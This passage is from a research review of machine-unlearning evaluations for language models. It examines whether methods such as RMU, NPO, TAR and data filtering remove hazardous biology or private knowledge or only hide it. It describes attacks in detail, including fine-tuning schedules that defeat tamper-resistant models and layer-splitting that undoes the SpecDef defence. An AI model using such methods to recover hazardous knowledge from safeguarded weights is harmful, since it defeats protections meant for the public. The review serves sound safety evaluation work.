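Rosati and colleagues then fine-tuned two models from *Deep Ignorance*, the unfiltered one and the strictly filtered one, on 1,173 of WMDP's biology questions and kept another 100 for testing. Each run had 293 updates of four questions each, and they repeated it with three random seeds that changed only the order of the questions. In some runs they first rescaled part of the model without changing its outputs, choosing the scales so that the filtered model learned faster and the unfiltered model learned more slowly.

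| Model | Median updates to first reach 60% on training questions | Final accuracy on training questions | Final accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, slowed | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, sped up | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling the filtered model closed the gap on the training questions and narrowed it from about 15 points to 6 on the held-out questions. Slowing the unfiltered model reversed the original ranking on both speed and held-out accuracy.

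Early in the paper, Rosati and colleagues call the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues reported "simply artifacts" of how the weights represent the model, and say that filtering may do little or nothing for tamper resistance. Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion they reach later, which they limit to "these runs and budget". There they describe their result as a limit on what information removal can guarantee, not on the usefulness of filtering.

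Accuracy on the training questions mostly measures how fast a model learns answers it has been shown. Accuracy on the held-out questions is more informative, but there are only 100, so sampling error can move a score by almost 10 points. A model can also improve on them without learning any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full test, so fine-tuning may partly teach the model how the questions are written.

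The comparison was also uneven. Rosati and colleagues made the filtered model learn faster but never tried to do the same for the unfiltered one, although their argument implies that each model should be judged at its fastest. 293 updates on multiple-choice questions is also a much smaller attack than the 10,000 steps on biology papers in the original study.

The slowed model's low score, and so the reversal, may reflect damage from the attack more than slow recovery. O'Brien and colleagues measured 52.8% for the unfiltered model before any attack, and rescaling cannot have changed that score. Unless the 100 held-out questions were unusually hard or the test format mattered, fine-tuning left the slowed model worse than it was at the start. Rescaling also does not change the difference in knowledge between the two models before the attack.

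### Retained but slow

The training-order example is artificial, but Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found slow relearning of retained knowledge in a trained network. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in modern language models, on sequences from an artificial grammar with four levels of rules, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only half the rules at each level. The network soon stopped generating sequences that used the deleted rules, but for much longer it could still interpret those rules in its input and use them to predict what came next.

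Luo and colleagues retrained the fine-tuned network on the full grammar. It relearned the deleted rules at the upper three levels faster than a network with random weights learned them. It was slower at the lowest level, because a new network learns those simple rules within very few steps, while the fine-tuned one first had to undo the suppression. This comparison comes from a single run, but it shows that the same network can relearn some retained knowledge quickly and some slowly.

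It is a warning sign when an unlearned model relearns more slowly than a model that never had the knowledge, because missing knowledge cannot explain the extra slowness. *UNO* (2025) reports such a case with image generators. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced fewer images of the forgotten class after 50 attack updates than a model retrained without that class, though on photographs of faces every unlearned model produced more. Glarou and Jaggi report a similar result with DETER, which made models much slower to fine-tune than filtering alone did. They leave open whether leftover knowledge or the organisation of the model's representations explains the difference.

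Every combination of knowledge and speed therefore occurs:

| | Fast to relearn | Slow to relearn |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge retained** | RMU on hazardous biology: ten samples from the retain set restored nearly all the lost accuracy | The lowest-level grammar rules in Luo and colleagues' network: slower than learning from random weights |
| **Knowledge removed or never learned** | The model that outputs $aX$ in Rosati and colleagues' example: one step | The English-only model that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned on Korean: much slower than a bilingual model trained to match its outputs |

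### Testing for answers the attacker never supplied

Deeb and Roger's held-out relearning test avoids much of this problem because it doesn't depend on speed. The attacker never trains on the tested facts, and a model cannot learn a random person's birth year from other people's birth years, however quickly it learns.

Information theory makes this precise. Let $w$ be the unlearned weights, $T$ the attacker's training text, $w'$ the weights after the attack and $Y$ the answer to a held-out question. If any randomness in the attack is unrelated to the answer, then

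$$I(Y; w') \le I(Y; w, T)$$

Fine-tuning can combine information from the weights and the fine-tuning text, but it cannot add information about the answer that the two together lack. Rescaling the model is reversible, so it doesn't change how much information they contain. If the text adds no information about the answer, reliably correct answers must come from the weights.

The design also allows a longer attack, which gives hidden knowledge more chance to reappear. A tester who trains a model on the same facts they later test must stop early to avoid teaching it the answers, whereas further training on independent facts does not teach them. The 100 held-out questions in Rosati and colleagues' experiment do not offer the same protection, because WMDP contains near-duplicates and answers that a model can guess from their wording.

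A failed held-out attack still doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent. The inequality limits how much an attack can recover, but a particular attack may recover less than the model contains. The two unfiltered models in the rescaling experiment contained the same information and underwent the same attack, but afterwards one scored 60.0% on held-out questions and the other 42.7%. A tester who saw only the lower score could easily have concluded that the model knew little.

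Researchers can make such a mistake less likely by trying more learning rates, longer training and different kinds of attack, and by checking that the attack can recover facts hidden on purpose. Even then, a different attack might recover more, and the same limit applies to the low scores of CIR and RepSelect.

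## Which methods were tested and how well they were tuned

The attacked models can show that unlearning in general hides knowledge rather than removing it only if their unlearning methods are representative (premise 3) and researchers applied those methods about as well as anyone can (premise 4). Whether these premises hold depends on how researchers chose their models and settings.

The table compares the design of four studies. Deeb and Roger, Łucki and colleagues, and Che and colleagues trained at least some of the unlearned models themselves. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked only models that other projects had released.

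| Study | Methods | Source of the models | Settings tried for unlearning | Settings tried for the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger | Gradient difference, RMU, random incorrect answer | Mostly their own | One number, the strength of unlearning | Six learning rates, up to six passes, best result kept |
| Łucki and colleagues | RMU, NPO, refusal training | Released RMU model, the others their own | None for RMU, a limited search for the others | Five classes of attack, but one configuration for fine-tuning |
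| Che and colleagues | Eight methods, including RMU, circuit breakers and TAR | Their own, plus one released TAR model | Eight stopping points per method, best one chosen before attack | Eleven attacks, best result kept |
| Rosati and colleagues | Nine unlearning or tamper-resistance methods, and data filtering | All released earlier | None | Five learning rates, three random seeds each |

### The attacker searches more than the defender

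Studies usually tune the attack more widely than the unlearning method. Deeb and Roger tried several versions of the attack's loss, learning rates (the size of each training step) and numbers of passes, but for each unlearning method they varied only the weight on one part of the loss. Łucki and colleagues attacked an RMU model that used its developers' published settings. Che and colleagues chose among eight stopping points, but the score they used did not account for resistance to attack.

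Deeb and Roger describe the ideal as a search on both sides. In simplified form, the developer's problem is

$$\min_{U}\ \max_{A}\ \text{accuracy}\big(A(U(\theta))\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $U$ for an unlearning method with its settings, and $A$ for an attack. The attacker looks for the $A$ that recovers the most, and the developer looks for the $U$ that makes this best result as low as possible. Running many attacks on one unlearned model estimates the maximum for a single $U$. The minimum over all of them stays unknown.

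Suppose a method has 20 possible settings, and accuracy is about 26% with all of them before any attack. After the strongest attack, accuracy is 60% with 19 of the settings and 35% with the other. A researcher who tunes on accuracy before the attack has a one-in-twenty chance of picking the good setting. The attack will probably succeed, and the researcher may conclude that the method doesn't work, although only the chosen setting failed.

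This imbalance weakens the conclusion that unlearning cannot work, but not the narrower conclusion that a particular released model was insecure. Even if better settings exist, they don't protect someone who relies on the released RMU model to withhold hazardous biology knowledge.

Deeb and Roger partly answer the objection, since they also attacked models with much stronger unlearning and still recovered most of the knowledge. But results also depended on the text format. In their WMDP comparison, gradient difference worked best when unlearning, attack and test all used multiple-choice questions and the loss covered only the answer. RMU did better than gradient difference when the forget set covered related material without necessarily containing the tested facts. For their main results they used plain sentences with every method because this gave the best balance across methods, so the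 format may not have suited some of them.

The attacker's search can also be too narrow. Łucki and colleagues used a single learning rate for all their fine-tuning attacks. They fine-tuned the RMU model on ordinary text, such as abstracts of biology papers, but the NPO model on multiple-choice questions made from such text. This difference in text may partly explain NPO's apparent advantage over RMU after fine-tuning on five samples.

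### Resistance that depends on the learning rate

Rosati and colleagues tested whether released models remain resistant when the attacker searches more widely. They fine-tuned each model on 1,020 of WMDP's biology questions and tested it on the other 255. Each run ended when accuracy passed 60%, when perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of how badly the model predicts that text) doubled, or after 510 steps. The table shows some of the average final accuracies, with the average number of steps in brackets.

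| Model | Before attack | Learning rate 0.000001 | Learning rate 0.000005 | Learning rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% (510) | 62.5% (40) | 65.1% (23) |
| NPO with SAM | 27.5% | 45.6% (510) | 60.5% (73) | 65.1% (63) |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% (510) | 60.9% (126) | 61.8% (66) |
| Data filtering | 40.8% | Not tested | Not tested | 61.8% (126) |
| Original Llama | 48.2% | 60.7% (93) | 65.1% (30) | 60.9% (10) |

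At the lowest learning rate, seven of the nine unlearned or tamper-resistant models did not pass 60% in 510 steps, but at eight times that rate all nine passed it within about 90 steps on average. TAR, for example, seemed almost immune at the lowest rate but passed 60% in about 126 steps at five times that rate. The nine included RepNoise, which Rosati had helped to develop. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the methods slowed recovery only at small learning rates.

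This is good evidence that the released models were not secure, but weak evidence that they still held the knowledge. The original Llama model began at 48%, so restoring what unlearning had removed would not be enough to pass 60%. The filtered model also passed 60%, although its developers had kept most of the hazardous material out of its training data. Part of the gain must come from what the attack taught the models about the subject or the style of the questions. The paper is also inconsistent about which version of Llama 3 was the original model, so comparisons with the original model's score are rough.

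A defence that Rosati and colleagues built themselves shows how little this test reveals about removal. Their method, SpecDef, uses the fact that training becomes unstable when the steps are too large for the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply its slope changes. If the curvature is at most $L$, a suitable learning rate is about $1/L$. SpecDef takes a weight matrix $W = P\Sigma Q^{\top}$, where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values (the factors by which the matrix stretches its inputs), and multiplies the largest ones by a big number to get $\tilde\Sigma$. It then adds a layer that cancels the change:

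$$\big(P\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}P^{\top}\big)\big(P\tilde\Sigma Q^{\top}\big) = P\Sigma Q^{\top}$$

The two matrices on the left multiply to give the original one, so the model's outputs don't change and its weights still contain everything they did before. But the curvature is now so high that any learning rate low enough to be stable is too low to have an effect. With a multiplier of 10,000, all the attacks ended with the model's perplexity doubling, even on a Llama model that had undergone no unlearning. This defence therefore passed a test that the filtered model failed, even though it removes nothing from the model.

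Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker can undo their defence, SpecDef, and a broad class of similar defences by adding layers to the model. Splitting each layer into $k$ layers reduces the largest singular value from $M$ to $M^{1/k}$, so with $k$ at 3, a value of a million falls to 100. In an experiment on a small model with every layer protected by a multiplier of 100,000, this attack made the model about four times as large, which might deter an amateur but not a well-funded attacker.

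Rosati and colleagues also left out some of the most relevant methods. They tested only methods with public models, because earlier disputes had made them wary of relying on their own implementations. That policy is reasonable, but it excluded CIR, one of the strongest counter-examples to the conclusion that unlearning only hides knowledge, and the method that Shilov and colleagues used to confine a subject to a few dedicated weights. The comparison also includes no model that combines unlearning with distillation. The claim that every earlier method failed therefore applies only to the models tested. The policy also gives developers a reason to keep their models private, since any model they publish may be broken in such a test.

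### How one setting can reverse a ranking

Even without an attack, how good a method looks can depend on its settings. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine unlearning methods on multimodal models, which take images as well as text. The models had to forget real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. The score was a model's performance on the concepts to keep minus its performance on the concepts to forget, measured on examples not used in unlearning.

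One comparison was between RMU and KL Min, which applies gradient ascent to the forget set while keeping the model's outputs on the retain set close to the original ones. When both methods used a learning rate of 0.00001 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, RMU was clearly better and KL Min seemed to do nothing. At 0.00005, KL Min was better by a wide margin. The ranking therefore depended on the learning rate, yet five of the eight earlier benchmarks that Chew and colleagues reviewed used the same settings for every method.

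Chew and colleagues then searched for the best settings for each method separately. On LLaVA, KL Min came third and RMU fifth, but on another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, KL Min came seventh and RMU fourth. For six of the eight methods with a learning rate, the best rate on Qwen was the highest one tried, so a higher rate might have worked better. KL Min was one of the six, and it had reduced performance on the forgotten concepts by only 2% to 3%.

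Chew and colleagues also found that, with the same settings, NPO made models forget recently fine-tuned facts much faster than facts from their original training. Settings that look strong enough on invented facts, which models learn through fine-tuning, may therefore be too weak for real ones. But the researchers did not attack any of the models, so they did not test whether better settings would have prevented recovery.

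The rule for choosing settings matters as well as the number of settings tried. For OpenUnlearning, Dorna and colleagues allotted 27 tuning trials to each of eight methods on TOFU. They chose the version with the highest harmonic mean of forgetting $F$ and general performance $G$,

$$\frac{2FG}{F+G}$$

which is high only if both are high. Dorna and colleagues argue that tuning against the forget set is legitimate, because developers know in advance what they want the model to forget. They oppose tuning with any measure that needs a never-trained reference, since a real developer would rarely have one. Their privacy measures need such a reference, so they used them only in the final ranking.

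As a result, the methods were tuned and ranked by different criteria. Gradient difference scored 0.97 on forgetting and 0.79 on general performance, and ranked first with a harmonic mean of 0.87. Including its privacy score of 0.003 lowered the mean to about 0.009 and moved it to last place, because the model had forgotten too much. The same change moved SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, from sixth to first. Gradient difference might have ranked higher with gentler settings, but the tuning rule favoured aggressive forgetting.

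The objection to tuning with unavailable information doesn't apply to attack results, because a developer can run a relearning attack without a reference model that was never trained on the data to be forgotten. Dorna and colleagues include relearning in their framework but think such tests are best suited to a final audit, partly because they take extra computation. But if developers wait until then, they find out how well a model resists attack only after they have fixed its settings.

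### Tuning in the papers that report success

Papers that propose a new method usually have the opposite imbalance, because the researchers know their own method best. Sondej and Yang used grid searches to choose how many components CIR removes from the activations and gradients. They set aside a fifth of the questions for development and reported results on the rest, which guards against settings that only suit the test questions. They tuned each of the older methods they compared it with in only five runs, which could easily miss good settings.

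They also allowed the older methods 30 times as much disruption. If Sondej and Yang are right that attacks can usually reverse unlearning done beyond 0.1% disruption, this apparently generous allowance mostly produced unlearning that would not last.

Sondej and Yang did make one check that could have helped the older methods. When they used circuit breakers to unlearn cybersecurity facts, the retain loss abruptly undid the earlier progress, so they also attacked the version with the lowest accuracy and found it even less robust. Another team's later replication of CIR leaves less doubt about tuning, because it compared the same loss with and without CIR's filter.

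*RepSelect* had the fairest tuning of the papers discussed here. The researchers gave every method, old or new, 30 trials and chose its settings by the results after an attack. The older methods still did far worse, which suggests that poor tuning is not the main reason they fail, at least when they are allowed to disrupt the model only slightly. This supports premise 4 for those methods. It also makes premise 3 the weaker of the two, because a different kind of method did much better under the same tuning rule.

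The remaining weakness is that RepSelect's developers also designed the attacks. They may have overlooked an attack that works well against their method, and tuning on a set of attacks can produce a model that resists only those attacks. TAR, for example, broke under small changes to its developers' attacks.

### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair comparison, every method would get an equally thorough search for good settings. Running the same number of trials for each isn't always enough, because a method with three settings is harder to tune than a method with one. If the best value found is at the edge of the range tested, as it often was for Chew and colleagues, the search should continue beyond that range.

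Researchers should then choose the settings by accuracy after an attack. This takes a lot of compute. The attack by Deeb and Roger takes 12 fine-tuning runs per model, with six learning rates and two choices of held-out facts, so tuning one method with 30 trials would take 360 runs. Researchers could use a shorter attack to screen the settings, then run the full attack on only the best few. The final test should use different facts and attacks from those used in tuning, because the chosen settings may just happen to do well on the ones used to choose them.

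The final attackers should also adapt to each method, because a fixed set of attacks would miss some weaknesses. Li and colleagues' prompt search failed against RMU, but Łucki and colleagues recovered much of the knowledge after redesigning the search around how RMU responds to hazardous topics. Rosati and colleagues likewise report that optimisers that use the curvature of the loss easily undid earlier defences against fine-tuning.

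Independent testing is much easier when developers release their models, as Deeb and Roger recommend. Releasing models also prevents arguments over whether an outsider implemented the method badly. Che and colleagues released 64 models, and Dorna and colleagues released more than 450. None of the studies discussed here combines tuning all methods equally on their results after attack with releasing the models and having outsiders attack them, so premise 4 has not been fully tested.

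One objection to this standard is that many users will run published code with its default settings. An attack on a model trained with those settings measures the protection these users will get, and a method that works only after hundreds of fine-tuning runs may be of little use to them. Chew and colleagues provide some support for this objection, since the best learning rate differed between their two models for four of the eight methods. On the fruit task with Qwen, training the model to say it doesn't know had almost no effect at three of the four learning rates they tried.

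The objection is strongest for a company that handles frequent deletion requests and cannot run a long search for each one. It is weaker for a developer who wants to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a large model once, before release, since the search would take little compute compared with training. Tests of default settings are therefore a good guide to how unlearning works in ordinary use, but they cannot show that a well-tuned method would still only hide knowledge.

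## Measuring partial removal

The claim that unlearning *only* hides knowledge depends on premise 5, that nearly everything the model originally knew came back. Researchers usually measure this by dividing accuracy after the attack by the original accuracy, which overstates the recovery.

Suppose a model scores 60% on four-option questions before unlearning, and 53% after unlearning and an attack. The raw recovery rate is 53/60, or 88%. This overstates how much knowledge remains, because a model that knew nothing would still get 25% right by guessing, which gives a recovery rate of 25/60, or 42%.

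Chance-corrected recovery takes the guesses out of both scores:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy after attack} - \text{chance}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

In the example this is (53 − 25) / (60 − 25), or 80%. A model that knows none of the answers now scores zero. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, the corrected score is also a ratio of the number of facts known. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to knowing about 47 facts in 100 and guessing the rest, and 53% corresponds to knowing about 37, which is 80% as many.

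This differs from the share of lost accuracy that an attack restores. If unlearning had lowered the score only from 60% to 50% and an attack had then raised it to 53%, the attack would have restored 30% of the loss, but the model would still have 80% of its original knowledge.

### Recalculating published results

The table applies both measures to two sets of biology results from WMDP. For Łucki and colleagues, the attack is fine-tuning on five forget-set samples, and the original accuracy is 64.4%. For Che and colleagues, the attack is the best tampering attack on each model, and the original accuracy is 71%, which the original model scored after the same attacks. The recovery figures were calculated for this report from the published accuracies, and they hold only for the attack budgets used.

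| Study | Method | Accuracy after attack | Raw recovery | Chance-corrected recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | RMU | 62.4% | 97% | 95% |
| | Refusal training | 57.3% | 89% | 82% |
| | NPO | 47.4% | 74% | 57% |
| Che and colleagues | ELM | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| | Gradient difference | 67% | 94% | 91% |
| | Representation rerouting | 66% | 93% | 89% |
| | RepNoise | 65% | 92% | 87% |
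| | RMU+LAT | 64% | 90% | 85% |
| | PB&J | 64% | 90% | 85% |
| | RMU | 57% | 80% | 70% |
| | TAR | 36% | 51% | 24% |

The correction barely changes the high figures but changes the low ones a lot. Premise 5 holds for ELM and for the RMU model that Łucki and colleagues attacked, roughly holds for several other methods, and does not hold for NPO and TAR within these budgets. NPO's figure rises to 70% after fine-tuning on ten retain-set samples and to about 100% after 1,000, so most of what seemed lost after the small attack was still there. TAR's 24% is hard to interpret because the model could barely write.

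RMU's two figures, 95% and 70%, come from different models, settings and attacks, so neither is a property of the method itself. With 1,273 questions, sampling error alone can move NPO's accuracy by almost three points either way, and its chance-corrected recovery by about seven.

### The birthdays again

Deeb and Roger reported raw recovery rates of at least 88% for facts from the model's original training. If the original model's accuracy was between 50% and 100%, correcting for chance lowers that minimum to between 76% and 84%, which is still most of the knowledge.

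Their invented birthdays give a very different result. Models unlearned with gradient difference and RIA scored below 35% after the attack. The paper shows the original model's accuracy only in a chart, but if it was 100%, subtracting 25% for guessing from both scores puts chance-corrected recovery below about 13%.

Recovery was below 6%, counting the never-trained model's 31.2% accuracy as zero recovery. It was below 5% if the original model scored 98%, as the separate model in the stress test did after learning the birthdays. A sampling error of 5.5 points in accuracy is about eight points on this recovery scale, so the result is indistinguishable from zero. The 31.2% and the attacked models' scores were each the best of several runs, so the comparison is reasonably fair. Premise 5 is false for these two methods on this dataset.

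### Why an ignorant model may score above 25%

WMDP scores need the same correction, but no one has run these attacks on a matching model that lacks the knowledge. Such a model could score well above 25% because some questions give away their answers.

Sondej and Yang looked for such questions after an attack partly reversed CIR's unlearning of cybersecurity facts. They gave a language model the questions, the answers and how much each had recovered, and asked whether anything in the text predicted recovery. Its output suggested that the right answer to a recovered question was often the most detailed option. The right answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions on which the attack had raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the other seven questions.

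That is 11 questions out of 21 against one out of seven. A gap at least this large in the same direction would appear by chance about once in eleven tries, so the numbers are only suggestive. One of the two questions that recovered most is more convincing evidence. It asks what the "max_len" setting does in a software-testing tool, and the right answer is that it sets the maximum length of a test input. Anyone who understands the abbreviation can answer correctly without having used the tool.

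O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. This rule requires no knowledge of biology, but by the formula above it would have a chance-corrected recovery of 53% in the experiment by Łucki and colleagues, only four points below NPO's 57%. Łucki and colleagues also fine-tuned the NPO model on multiple-choice questions, which could have taught it something about how such questions are written.

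The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data scored about 40% before any attack. If a version of Zephyr without the knowledge also scored 40%, RMU's recovery would be 92%, almost unchanged, but NPO's would fall from 57% to 30%. TAR's would be negative, meaning that the model scored lower than one without the knowledge would. Uncertainty about the floor therefore matters much more for methods that may have removed some knowledge than for those that clearly failed.

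### Measures finer than accuracy

Accuracy changes only when a model's first choice changes. The probability that the model gives to the right answer is a more sensitive measure. Suppose that on every four-option question, a model gives the right option 40% and each of the others 20%, so its accuracy is 100%. If unlearning lowers the right option to 22% and raises the others to 26%, accuracy falls to zero, although the probability of the right answer has fallen by less than half.

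Sondej and Yang found that allowing CIR to disrupt the model by 1% instead of 0.1% hardly improved the model's resistance to attack. They used answer probability to check whether this was because accuracy had already reached the level of guessing and could not fall further. The probability of generating the harmful answer kept falling, so unlearning was still happening but did not survive the attack.

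Glarou and Jaggi likewise measured the loss on the text of the right answer, because a small model's accuracy can stay near chance while its predictions change. But both measures depend on wording. A model may give a correct phrase a low probability because it gives a higher one to another wording of the same answer.

Prediction loss can also give a minimum for the amount of information left in the weights. Let $Y$ be the answer, $w$ the weights and $q(Y)$ the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Then

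$$I(Y; w) \ge H(Y) - \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(Y)\right]$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer without the model, and the last term is the average loss in bits. The inequality holds because predictions made from the weights can't, on average, be better than the information in the weights allows.

If each person's birth year is one of four equally likely options, $H(Y)$ is 2 bits. If a model gives the right year a probability of 0.5 every time after a held-out attack, its loss is 1 bit, so at least 1 of the 2 bits about each person must have survived. If it gives the right year a probability of 0.25 every time, its loss is 2 bits and the lower bound on what survived is zero, so we can't tell how much information remains.

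The minimum can also be far too low. Suppose unlearning has taught the model to avoid the right year, so that it assigns 1% to that year and 33% to each wrong one. The loss is about 6.6 bits, and the formula gives a useless minimum of −4.6. But anyone who noticed the pattern could choose the year the model rates least likely and be right every time, so the weights still contain both bits. A tester can detect this by using some of the facts to learn how the model's probabilities relate to the truth, then applying that rule to the others.

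$H(Y)$ is rarely known for real facts. A practical substitute is the loss of a reference model that was never trained on those facts, but this gives an estimate rather than a guaranteed minimum, because the reference may predict the answer less well than general knowledge would allow.

### Measures of the relearning curve

Another approach is to count the training steps or tokens an attacker needs to reach a chosen level of performance. This measures the attacker's effort, which is an uncertain guide to how much knowledge remains. This count can also rank methods differently from measures taken before the attack. In the largest models that Glarou and Jaggi trained, filtering followed by RMU suppressed medical answers more than DETER did before the attack, raising the loss on them by 4.69 over the unfiltered model, compared with 4.09 for DETER. But the DETER model needed about 14 times as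 many fine-tuning tokens to reach the threshold on medical papers.

A single threshold doesn't measure what happens after the model crosses it. Glarou and Jaggi also tested token filtering, which hides individual medical words during pretraining instead of removing whole documents. In the largest model, this delayed the attacker for 0.23 million tokens, about a ninth as long as DETER. But when they continued the attack well beyond the threshold, the two models ended with about the same loss on medical questions.

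The area under the relearning curve averages recovery over all steps of the attack. Suppose recovery rises steadily from zero to 80% and then stays there, taking 10 steps in one model and 100 in another. For a 100-step attack, the average is 76% for the first model and 40% for the second. For a 1,000-step attack, it is about 80% and 76%. The measure therefore combines the amount recovered with the speed of recovery, and a longer attack gives speed less weight.

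Some researchers report the highest point on the curve. Sondej and Yang did this because some of their attacks had run past their best point, but they first averaged accuracy over groups of ten passes through the training data. This smoothing helps because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, especially with only a few dozen questions. A never-trained reference should go through the same procedure, since picking its best score raises the baseline too.

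### Asking the same question many times

Most tests look at one reply per question, usually the one the model produces when it always picks the most likely next token. Chat services normally add some randomness, so users who ask again may get a different answer. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured the risk over repeated replies:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(S_1, \dots, S_k)\right]$$

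where $S_j$ is the score of reply $j$, from 0 for no leak to 1 for the full answer. If each reply is simply right or wrong, leak@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ replies is right.

They generated 200 replies to each question. If $c$ of $n$ replies leak the answer, their estimate for that question is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is one minus the share of possible batches of $k$ that contain no leak. With 2 leaks in 200 replies, a single reply has a 1% chance of leaking, but a batch of 128 has an 87% chance of containing a leak.

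The table shows their results on TOFU for a small Llama model sampled with high randomness. A separate language model judged whether each reply implied the right answer.

| Model | 1 reply | 8 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Never trained on the forgotten authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
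| RULE with gradient difference | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that existing methods give only an illusion of forgetting is too strong. A model that had never seen the authors (second row) still answered 62.2% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 replies, because many answers, such as a writer's genre, are easy to guess. Measured from that baseline, ordinary sampling over 128 replies recovered 81% of the knowledge after gradient difference but only 47% after NPO, which means NPO kept about half of it from being recovered this way.

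With enough replies, a model can guess a correct answer by luck. One question based on the news articles in MUSE asks for the new number of a Polish bus route that used to be 666. A model retrained without the relevant article gave the right answer, 669, in at least one of 64 replies.

RULE, their own method, repeatedly samples replies from the model during unlearning, adds leaking replies to the forget set, and unlearns those too. Its 4.1% is far below the never-trained model's 62.2%, so the model must be avoiding answers that a model without the knowledge would sometimes guess. That may be what a chat provider wants, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

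Multiple-choice tests need even more care. A model that picks one of four letters at random has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight tries. On WMDP, the score of a model unlearned with NPO stayed at 26% however many times Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled it. When they added a fifth option for not knowing the answer, the model chose it more than 90% of the time, so the flat score reflected avoidance of the questions.

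Sampling settings also affect how much a model leaks. With repeated sampling, leaks increased most when the model could draw on unlikely tokens, and barely increased when it was limited to the most likely ones. A company that controls how its model generates text can reduce this risk without further unlearning, but anyone who downloads the weights can choose their own settings.

### Forgetting that relearning did not reverse

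*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of lasting removal inside the model. It classified forgetting by whether relearning could reverse it and whether it was catastrophic, meaning that performance on the retain set also collapsed. Ideally, unlearning produces forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

To measure internal change, the study compared each layer's activations before and after unlearning. It checked whether the main direction of variation had changed, how similar the overall patterns were, and how far the average activation had moved. Averaging that movement over all layers gives the mean PCA distance. The study also measured how sensitive the model was to changes in its weights.

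In one experiment, Yi-6B underwent 100 successive unlearning requests by gradient ascent, involving research abstracts and computer code. Accuracy on the forget set began at 78.9%. With a low learning rate, it fell to 9.1% and returned to 80.0% after relearning on the forget set. With a learning rate six times as high, it fell to zero and recovered only to 2.1%. Both models had very low accuracy before relearning, but their mean PCA distances were about 12 and 133, respectively. In this experiment, PCA distance distinguished temporary from permanent damage when accuracy before relearning did not.

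The relearning text was the forget set itself, so a return to 80.0% may partly reflect new learning. Several models ended above their original accuracy. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may have helped these models learn better features, but training on the test material is a simpler explanation.

Their main experiments never produced ideal forgetting, and retraining on even a tenth of the forget set restored performance. They then combined gradient difference with WAGLE, a technique that updates only the most influential weights, and restricted what the attacker could train on. In one run, forget-set accuracy fell from 78.9% to 37.8%, and relearning on half the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. In another, accuracy fell to 27.8%, and relearning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%.

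Xu and colleagues call this "seemingly irreversible", and the qualifier matters. They gave these attackers none of the forget set, although a small part of it had reversed the unlearning in their main experiments. Retain-set accuracy also fell from 65.5% to 55.9% in the first run and 51.4% in the second, which is substantial damage but not a collapse. The mean PCA distance in the first run was 11.8, almost the same as in the gradient ascent model that recovered completely. The poor recovery may therefore be due more to the weaker attack than to any difference inside the model.

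Two categories are also too few for some of Xu and colleagues' results. After 100 requests at the high learning rate, NPO's forget-set accuracy was 37.8%. Relearning on the forget set raised it to 57.0%, about halfway back to the original. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that exact boundaries between the categories are hard to set.

### Half of every fact, or all of half the facts

An average can also hide how the loss is spread across facts. If the original model has learned 100 facts, each with four equally likely answers, it holds 200 bits. One unlearned model might narrow every answer to two equally likely options, while another retains 50 facts in full and has lost the other 50 completely. Both retain 100 bits, so the average loss is half in each case.

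The first model scores 50% on the test and the second scores 62.5%. After correcting for chance, the scores are 33% and 50%. The models also pose different risks. If a harmful project needs ten of the facts, there is less than a one-in-a-thousand chance that the second model has retained all ten, and the attacker would have to find about five elsewhere. None of the first model's answers is certain, but an attacker who can check each one separately needs at most twenty tries to get all ten right.

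Suppose each fact is a private fact about a different person. The first model leaks some information about everyone. The second fully reveals the facts about 50 people and nothing about the other 50, and its good average does not protect the 50 who are exposed.

The TOFU results suggest that real leaks are unevenly spread across questions, with some leaking often and others rarely. NPO's model leaked in 20.6% of single replies. If every question had leaked at that rate, at least one of eight replies would have contained a leak 84% of the time, but the actual figure was 47.6%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar problem with tests that look only at the model's most likely reply. These tests indicated successful unlearning, but for 38% of the questions the upper limit on expected leakage was above 10%. Methods with identical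 scores on these tests also had very different spreads of leakage over repeated replies.

### When partial removal is not enough

For some purposes, partial removal may be useless. Someone who uses a legal right to erasure wants their data gone, and it isn't gone if the model still reveals their address half as often as before. Removing 99 of 100 facts doesn't help if the remaining one is all someone needs to complete a dangerous project. Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that even a single leaked reply can be catastrophic, and Deeb and Roger's condition for full removal allows no remaining information.

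By this standard, the difference between RMU's 95% and NPO's 57% is irrelevant, because both methods failed. But their failure doesn't show whether they only hid the knowledge.

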